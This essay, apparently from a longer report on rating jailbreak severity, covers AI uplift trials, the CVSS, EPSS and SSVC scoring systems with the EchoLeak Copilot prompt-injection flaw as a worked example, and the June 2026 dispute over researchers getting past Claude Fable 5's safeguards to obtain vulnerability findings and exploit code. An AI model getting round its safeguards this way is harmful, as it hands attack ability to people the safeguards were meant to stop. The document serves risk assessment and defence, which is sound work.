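In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, which means attacking a computer network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 participants by similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The researchers awarded points for each weakness a participant demonstrated, with more for serious ones.

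| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Participants who found a weakness inside the internal network | 65% | 15% |
| Participants who went outside the permitted targets | 75% | 10% |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The share who got into the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 points, ignoring the pairing. A trial of only 40 people can therefore be enough to detect an effect this large clearly. The same agent working alone scored 76 but never got into the internal network, so in this setup a person and the agent together could do something the agent couldn't do by itself.

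People with AI also made 505 attempts on targets they had been told to leave alone, compared with eight by people without it. Four participants made most of these attempts. Someone who jailbreaks a hacking model may therefore damage systems they never meant to touch, and a rating based only on the attacker's goal would not include that damage.

The comparison group had no AI at all, which limits what a rater can conclude from the trial. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI for it in the previous year. For attackers like them, the uplift from jailbreaking one more model could be much smaller than the uplift measured in the trial.

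Evidence about complete beginners is thinner. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a systems engineer with no hacking experience solved four of five competition challenges using an AI tool. The study compared this one person with competition entrants, so it can't show how the engineer would have done without the tool.

### Old models, missing safeguards and poor prompts

Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, according to Righetti, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The team expects future trials to find more uplift. The forecasters were more cautious, predicting after they learned the 2025 result that 7% of participants with AI would finish if the trial were repeated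 in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

The failure to find a significant difference therefore becomes weaker evidence with each generation of models. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use in between. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological risk, warns that slow evaluations graded by experts may become impractical or outdated. Faster tests become outdated too. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer reveal anything about what new models can do, although a harder set still does.

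Safeguards are a less serious objection to the Active Site result. The organisers had switched off the classifiers, so blocked questions from that source can't explain the lack of a clear effect. Switching them off also makes the trial more relevant to jailbreaks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

Testing a model with its safeguards on gives little information about what people could do with it if those safeguards failed. Anthropic (2026) released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 with additional safeguards for biology and hacking, and Claude Mythos 5 without them. A rater judging a jailbreak that defeats those safeguards in Fable 5 should look at what people can do with Mythos 5.

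The volunteers may also have used AI badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, though pictures might have helped them troubleshoot. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outscored novices who had access to them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. A determined attacker with months to practise might get much more out of the same models.

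But real novices also prompt badly, so a trial that trained everyone to prompt expertly would overstate what most of them could do. Active Site gave each participant four hours of training in using AI, and those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. A rater can reasonably assume that someone who devised a jailbreak prompts better than someone who copied it from a forum.

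### Novices or experts

Trials with novices may be testing the wrong group. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts gain added capability before novices do, and that the experts' gains matter more for the worst risks. A novice needs help with nearly every step, but an expert may need it with only one.

The uplift formula shows how this could work. Suppose a model doubles the chance of success for each of 10,000 novices, from 0.001% to 0.002%. That adds 0.1 expected attacks. If it also raises the chance for each of 50 trained people from 2% to 3%, that adds 0.5. The trained people account for five times as much added harm, even though their chance of success rose by a smaller proportion.

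Experts can also read the literature critically and may have colleagues to ask, so a model's help may replace resources they already had. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that governments and similarly equipped groups will gain less in relative terms, though a modest improvement could matter more when combined with their staff and equipment. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, which is sensible because an average would hide the differences between them.

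The evidence on experts is still thin. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an AI specialist and gave each team 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5 on a task in defending crops against disease. Two teams led by general microbiologists produced better plans than every team led by a specialist in plant disease. The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure the time saved, but reviewers estimated that the same work would have taken at least two months without AI.

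If beginners need help with nearly every step and leading specialists need little, the most worrying group may be the people in between, who can already do laboratory work but lack particular knowledge. Active Site's participants had too little experience to represent this group.

### Rating a single jailbreak after a null result

The Active Site result sets a rough ceiling for some jailbreaks. Its AI group had several leading models without classifiers for eight weeks, which is more than a jailbreak of any one of those models would provide. A jailbreak of a mid-2025 model therefore probably raised the completion rate by no more than about seven percentage points for similar novices doing similar work in the same time. For every 100 such people, a rater should enter a range of zero to seven additional completions rather than only zero, because there may be an effect that the trial could not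 detect.

A real attacker would face more obstacles than the participants did, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. A rater can use the ceiling to reject a claim that a 2025 jailbreak would have let most beginners build a virus, but not to dismiss a jailbreak of a model released in late 2026. Nor can it support a low rating for a jailbreak that unlocks hacking, where the trial evidence supports a higher one.

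In the invented case, the man with the dangerous bacterium has some laboratory training and is stuck at a particular point. The average result for undergraduates who had never done such work is weak evidence of how much the model helped him. The conversation is better evidence, because a biologist can read it and check whether the advice was correct, whether it addressed his actual problem and whether he could have found it with an ordinary search. Expert-sounding advice is not enough, as Amazon's chemistry results show. If the advice was correct and hard to find elsewhere, the rater should treat the jailbreak as serious and should not lower the rating because of a null result from 2025.

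## How software flaws are scored, and why the scores are disputed

A trial of added capability can take months, which is too slow for a security team with hundreds of software flaws to sort. Many such teams rate flaws from 0 to 10 using CVSS. Anthropic modelled CJS, its proposed scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help, on CVSS. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that a rating typically took five minutes and that raters often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings.

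### From eight judgements to a score

An advisory council to the US government commissioned CVSS in 2003, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since 2005. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many published scores still use version 3.1, from 2019.

Under version 3.1, a rater judges a flaw on eight base metrics. Seven of them have numerical weights, which *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists in full. The weights in brackets apply when scope is "changed".

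| Metric | What the rater judges | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs preparation or special knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68), high 0.27 (0.50) |
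| User interaction | Whether somebody else must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information leaks | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How much of the service stops working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

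The first four weights give a figure for how easy the attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

The last three give a figure for the damage:

loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

The rest depends on scope, as NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out. If scope is unchanged:

impact = 6.42 × loss

score = impact + exploitability

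If scope is changed:

impact = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The rater rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 to 10 are Critical.

If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is. This is why the laboratory jailbreak can score 0.

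### EchoLeak's two scores

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has two version 3.1 ratings in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (Critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (High).

The two raters agreed about the attack. It came over a network, had low complexity, and needed neither prior access nor any action by the victim:

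exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

They also agreed that confidentiality suffered a total loss and availability none. NVD judged that integrity was unaffected and scope unchanged:

loss = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

Microsoft judged that there was a low loss of integrity and that scope had changed:

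loss = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568

impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368¹⁵ = 4.717

score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

Changing one judgement at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap.

| Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None (NVD's rating) | 7.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low (Microsoft's rating) | 9.3 |

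Both views of scope are defensible. Copilot was the faulty component, but the stolen data could come from Teams or SharePoint, so Microsoft could say the damage spread to other products. NVD could reply that Copilot already had permission to read all of that data, so the attacker crossed no new boundary. Self-interest doesn't explain this gap, because Microsoft had a reputation to protect and still gave the higher score.

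Microsoft's rating also recorded that no exploit code was known and that an official fix existed. CVSS has an optional "temporal" score that multiplies the base score by 0.91 for the lack of exploit code and by 0.95 for the fix, which lowers it from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.1 (High). A company that fixes Critical flaws within a week and High ones within a month could therefore set either deadline from Microsoft's rating alone, depending on which score it used.

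### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 dropped the scope metric. Raters now judge damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems separately, so they can record what EchoLeak did to Copilot and to the company's files without first deciding where the boundary lies. User interaction has three levels instead of two, which distinguish a victim who only uses the product normally from one who has to take a specific step for the attack to work. Version 4.0 also replaced the version 3.1 equation with a method that sorts combinations of metrics into groups, which experts ranked by severity, and adjusts the score within each group.

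Evidence about actual attacks has a larger role in CVSS 4.0 than in earlier versions. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the score assumes the worst about both the threat and the setting unless a rater enters something else. Supplemental metrics record further facts without changing the score. In Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, Clint Merrill of the threat intelligence company Flashpoint points out that raters will have to recalculate scores more often as new information about exploits arrives. Many may not do so, since only 55% of the people surveyed by Wunder and colleagues used the optional adjustments in earlier versions at work. If a team skips them in version 4.0, its scores will keep the worst-case assumptions.

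### Where the weights came from

The group that maintains CVSS developed the version 3 equation in 2014 and 2015. According to Mell and colleagues, its members first described a set of real flaws using the base metrics and sorted them into five levels of severity. Mathematicians under contract then looked for an equation that would put every flaw in the right range of scores. They couldn't find one that always did, so the specification allows a deviation of half a point. The specification doesn't explain the choice of weights, or why one term is raised to the 15th power.

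In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021), Spring, Householder and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a replacement for CVSS. They complain that the CVSS maintainers have never justified the formula, either formally or with data.

A related objection is that "none", "low" and "high" are only ranked. Nobody has measured the distances between them, but the formula depends on those distances. Suppose one flaw causes only a total loss of confidentiality, while another causes a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With EchoLeak's attack conditions and unchanged scope, the first scores 7.5 and the second 7.3. If the weight for "low" were 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second would score 7.6, higher than the first. Aitel (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, calls the scale a buggy way of putting complex qualitative data on a number line.

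Mell and colleagues, including Spring, have a good reply to part of this criticism. They asked 12 of the maintainers to compare 66 combinations of metrics that together describe 90% of the flaws in NVD. They merged the answers with a voting procedure, then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that agreed with the merged answers. The official scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, so a strange-looking formula can still reproduce expert opinion well.

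The test was generous because many sets of scores would have fitted the experts' answers, and the researchers measured how far the CVSS scores were from the nearest set. The experts also came from the group responsible for CVSS. Their agreement with the formula can't show that higher-scoring flaws do more damage in practice.

The boundary between High and Critical falls between 8.9 and 9.0, and it is odd for that tenth of a point to decide whether a team works through the weekend. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon, argues that a score of 8.9 is about 60% High and 40% Critical, because CVSS is accurate only to within half a point. That calculation mistakes the half-point figure for a margin of error around every score. Mell and colleagues explain that it is the furthest that any flaw in the original set fell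 outside its intended range.

### Raters who disagree with each other and with themselves

Even a perfect formula would give unreliable scores if raters entered different judgements. Wunder and colleagues asked each participant to rate four flaws from short descriptions. Participants had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, but few had taken FIRST's training courses and about 30% had never read the official documents.

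Raters had the most trouble with scope, which accounts for more of the EchoLeak gap than integrity does. For each of five flaws, about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Two raters picked at random would then agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). One participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting "10 coin tosses".

Raters also had difficulty scoring user interaction. One of the flaws let an attacker plant a malicious script on a web page, and the script ran whenever somebody opened the page. Under the official guidance, opening the page counts as user interaction, but only 58% of raters scored it that way. Prompt injection raises the same question when a hidden instruction takes effect only after the user asks an assistant for a summary. If NVD had counted such a request as user interaction when it scored EchoLeak, the score would have fallen from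 7.5 to 6.5, which is Medium.

Some raters misunderstood the metrics. Availability officially covers whether a service works, not whether its data still exists, but 57% of participants thought it covered both. The distinction matters when scoring an incident in which a coding agent deletes a customer's database.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, along with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level than before. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed level. In the main survey, years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate.

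These figures probably overstate the usual level of disagreement, because the researchers chose metrics and flaws that experts had found contentious. Two of the four flaws in the repeat survey consisted of a missing precaution, which some participants didn't consider a vulnerability. But the flaws were of common types, so security teams are likely to meet these disagreements in ordinary work.

The people who know a piece of software best don't always decide how its flaws are scored. *CVSS is dead to us*, a blog post from the project behind the widely used data transfer tool curl, describes one such case. Curl's security team rated a flaw low because it required an unusual set of circumstances, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scored it 9.1.

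Language models could apply the scoring rules more uniformly, but they haven't removed the problem. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had six models rate more than 31,000 flaws from their published descriptions. The best model, GPT-5, matched the official rating for user interaction 89% of the time, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common answer. For attack complexity, it matched 84.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for always choosing the most common answer. Newer models may do better, but the six models made many of the same mistakes, partly because the descriptions left out necessary details. EchoLeak's official description is a single sentence that doesn't mention scope or integrity, so no model could reliably infer Microsoft's rating from it.

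### Severity used as risk

A CVSS base score estimates how bad a flaw is in general, not how likely anyone is to attack it or how much an attack would harm a particular organisation. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* notes that version 3.1 made this explicit and warned against using CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk.

Organisations still treat the CVSS base score as the risk they face. Art Manion, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, criticised this in a TechTarget interview, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Some rules encourage the practice. Card-payment standards, for example, set a limit of 4.0, according to FIRST's user guide. To pass, a company has to fix a flaw scoring 4.1 even if nobody has ever attacked it, and it gets no credit for first fixing a 3.9 that criminals are using.

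This wastes effort because attackers use only a small minority of published flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no more than choosing at random. Bruce, a member of Intel's product security team giving a personal opinion, replied to the Carnegie Mellon critics in 2019 that such misuse was a failure of basic vulnerability management, not of CVSS. That is a fair defence of the formula but a less persuasive one of the whole system, since scoring flaws from 0 to 10 encourages people to sort by score.

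### EPSS: predicting exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw and data from companies that watch for attacks. Its estimates change as new evidence arrives.

Resilient Cyber reports that version 3 of EPSS performed 82% better than earlier versions, and that it can cover the same risk as a CVSS-based strategy with one-eighth of the work. Suppose a company fixes 800 flaws under its CVSS rule, 40 of which attackers would have used. At the reported ratio, EPSS would let it fix as many of those dangerous flaws by fixing only 100 in total.

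That is a large saving, but only for an organisation that cares solely about how many exploited flaws it closes. EPSS doesn't account for the value of the system at risk. A 2% chance of an attack on a hospital's drug pumps may deserve attention before a 20% chance of an attack on its staff canteen's website. EPSS also depends on attacks that somebody notices, so a spy who quietly uses a flaw against three embassies may add little to its data.

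An EPSS estimate can also be high for a flaw that has already been fixed. On 16 November 2026, GCVE listed EchoLeak's estimate as 7.17%, higher than for about 94% of flaws, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier and customers had nothing to patch. The estimate may reflect the attention EchoLeak received, but it doesn't help a security team decide what to do.

EPSS scores only flaws that have a CVE identifier, and many model failures don't have one. Predicting exploitation also requires a long record of which flaws attackers have exploited. For jailbreaks, most of that record would be in developers' private logs, and attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware leave no logs with the developer. A developer could build a similar scoring system from its own records, but it would have to avoid assuming that no misuse occurred just because it detected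 none.

### SSVC: choosing an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), Carnegie Mellon's replacement for CVSS, gives raters an action to take instead of a score. They answer a few questions in words and follow the answers through a decision tree. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* suggests four outcomes: defer, fix on the normal schedule, fix sooner than scheduled ("out-of-cycle"), or fix immediately. Companies that write software and companies that use it have different trees because they face different decisions.

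For users of software, the questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, how useful the flaw would be to an attacker, and how badly an attack would affect people and the organisation's work. Under a rule in *Enumerating Action Priority*, a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited gets "defer" or "scheduled", unless its impact on people would be very high, in which case it gets "out-of-cycle".

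CISA's SSVC entry for EchoLeak records no known exploitation. If customers had needed to patch EchoLeak themselves, most could therefore have waited for routine maintenance, despite its score of 9.3. Waiting would have freed staff to fix flaws already under attack, but a company might reasonably refuse to wait until someone had been attacked if a thief could take its mail without any user clicking anything.

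SSVC may suit the laboratory jailbreak better than CVSS does. Spring and colleagues define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow somebody to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, and a developer's rule against helping with weapons could count as such a policy. The exception for harm to people would then raise the jailbreak's priority before anyone had misused it. But SSVC wasn't designed for this, and somebody would still have to judge how much the advice helped.

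Ratings can also differ when they use words instead of numbers. An entry dated 11 June 2025 in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial", while CISA's record from three days later lists it as "total".

SSVC's performance is also harder to judge, because it recommends an action, and whether that action is right depends on what the organisation values. Spring and colleagues called their trees hypotheses that needed testing before anyone could consider them fit for use. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered all federal agencies to adopt the approach and set their patching order by four facts: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control the flaw would give them. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* turns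 the answers into deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade. In the worst cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker has already broken in.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* presents the order as a break with years of patching by CVSS score. Agencies have 180 days to comply, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, so figures on how well the order works won't be available for some time.

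### CVSS as a shared language

Most people who complain about CVSS plan to keep using it. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, a large majority said different raters give the same flaw different scores, yet at least three-quarters found the system useful. Participants valued it for explaining a flaw to customers and colleagues who already knew the scale. One liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

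That participant identified the best part of the system. Every CVSS score comes with a line of abbreviations that records the judgement on each metric. A reader who compares Microsoft's line for EchoLeak with NVD's can quickly see that the two disagree only about scope and integrity. If each had published only a label such as "Critical" or "High", readers would have had to guess why they differed. The questions behind the metrics are useful even to a security team that ignores the total score, and EPSS or SSVC can then help the team decide what to patch.

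### Fifty-six attacks on language models

CVSS may not capture the differences that matter between flaws in AI models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injections, two kinds of jailbreak, model theft and training data poisoning. They rated every attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, while the OWASP Risk Rating combines likelihood with impact.

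The scores barely varied between attacks. Schemes with more general factors distinguished the attacks somewhat better than schemes such as CVSS, which use fixed sets of values. The paper concludes that many existing factors are unsuitable for attacks on language models and that raters need new ones.

One likely reason is that many of these attacks begin with someone typing into a chatbot over the internet, without special access or anyone else's help. So four of the eight CVSS metrics hardly change, whether the attacker wants a rude poem or instructions for a weapon. The impact metrics don't separate those two answers either, since neither breaches a system.

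Averaging could also have narrowed the spread of the scores, since it tends to pull unusual ratings towards the middle. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) did the rating, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged their answers and checked the reasoning. To test the approach, they compared the models' answers with existing ratings of nine older software flaws. The models reproduced the full CVSS rating for seven of the nine but the full SSVC rating for only one. Even the CVSS result may overstate the models' accuracy, since their training data could have included the published scores.

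More varied scores aren't necessarily better, since random scores would also vary widely. A stronger test would take attacks whose consequences are known, have people who don't know the outcomes rate them, and check whether the more harmful attacks scored higher.

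## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. By the night of 12 June no customer could use either model, because the US government considered a jailbreak of Fable 5 a threat to national security, though Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor.

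The safeguards mattered because they restricted access to advanced hacking ability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in a sensitive area such as hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the release, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 had lost its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, though Anthropic doesn't consider revealing the system prompt a model failure.

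Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company had examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, while the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that its strongest protections were classifiers that run separately from the model, and that a review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed them to obtain dangerous content.

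If Anthropic is right about where the answers came from and what they contained, the answers added almost nothing to what people could already do. But its claim that there was no jailbreak depends on a narrow definition. The company said a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, which means a harmless jailbreak can't exist. Three weeks later, Anthropic defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and described those reported for Fable 5 so far as minor. The later definition is more useful because it lets a rater record that a safeguard failed and then ask how much the failure mattered.

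### Amazon's report reaches the White House

In the days after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). By the same account, the government learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'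 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Accounts of Amazon's role differ. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable #3*, cites a Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broader concerns about AI. He also cites an anonymous source who said the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

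The White House then had the National Security Agency (NSA) check the findings, and the agency concluded that the safeguards could be removed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. A jailbreak claim from another researcher reportedly also alarmed officials, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* doesn't name the researcher. It may have been Pliny, but the detailed accounts of the government's decision focus on Amazon.

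### The shutdown on 12 June

The two sides gave different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited an unspecified national security threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

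US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. It described the finding as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The statement did not mention the exploit demonstration, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. The omission was significant because working exploit code is closer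 to an attack than a description of a flaw is.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

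This is a good uplift test for the outputs in the report. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so attackers would have had it even without Fable 5. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The uplift from these particular outputs was close to zero compared with the AI models already available in mid-2026.

The result might be different with an older baseline. All eight models are recent, so comparing Fable 5 with them could miss small gains that add up over successive models. Anthropic did not report a comparison with web search or with the best models of 2023. Web search might also have done well, though, because some of the flaws were already public.

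The test also provides little evidence of how much more Fable 5 could have done, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to reveal the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Similarly, if a chess grandmaster and seven club players all solve an easy puzzle, that doesn't show they are equally good at chess.

### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She created Microsoft's first bug bounty and serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

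According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. Fable 5 had refused an initial request, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its later output into working test scripts. She considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work and thought that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence. She also thought the government had misread the report.

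Her description of the material is the most detailed evidence from anyone outside the dispute, and it supports Anthropic's claim of low uplift. Her conclusion that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail is less convincing, because she told the Washington Examiner that they were trying to bypass one, and Fable 5 had refused before they got their results. A request can be useful to defenders even if the developer meant to block it. Her argument works better as a criticism of where Anthropic had set the limit.

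Moussouris's account calls for caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and few others could check what she said. Some officials distrusted her for political reasons, and the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but her politics have no bearing on whether the flaws were already public. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. Their letter is useful evidence about other models, which many of them use at work, but not about what Amazon found.

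### The officials' case

The government had good reasons to take the report seriously. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, described its source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company suffered, so it was less likely to raise a false alarm. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so it was not entirely impartial.

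Officials also thought that the model behind the safeguards was unusually dangerous. One told Axios that the administration did not view other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 therefore didn't address the officials' main worry, which was about abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked and that only safeguards kept from Fable 5's users. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past those safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

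Anthropic had contributed to this worry by repeatedly saying that the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Sacks argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. His argument would be strong if Amazon had gained access to those skills, but neither Moussouris's account nor Anthropic's suggests that it had.

The officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially maintained that this was "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Officials called export controls "a last resort", according to a Politico account cited by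 IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

A short pause would have been reasonable, because the model was three days old, the warning came from a credible company, and nobody had had much time to find out how far the technique went. Mowshowitz ridicules the government's case and denies that there was any jailbreak, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked and argued with them afterwards. That would have set a useful precedent for future cases where the danger is real.

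The order itself is harder to defend because it also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's approved users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. Removing both models also took a strong defensive tool away from organisations that were using it to find and repair their own flaws.

The government also had concerns unrelated to the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Albergotti (2026) reported that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the controls, in *White House’s export limits on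 Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. Because the government may have had several motives, the force of its response is a poor measure of how severe officials thought the jailbreak was.

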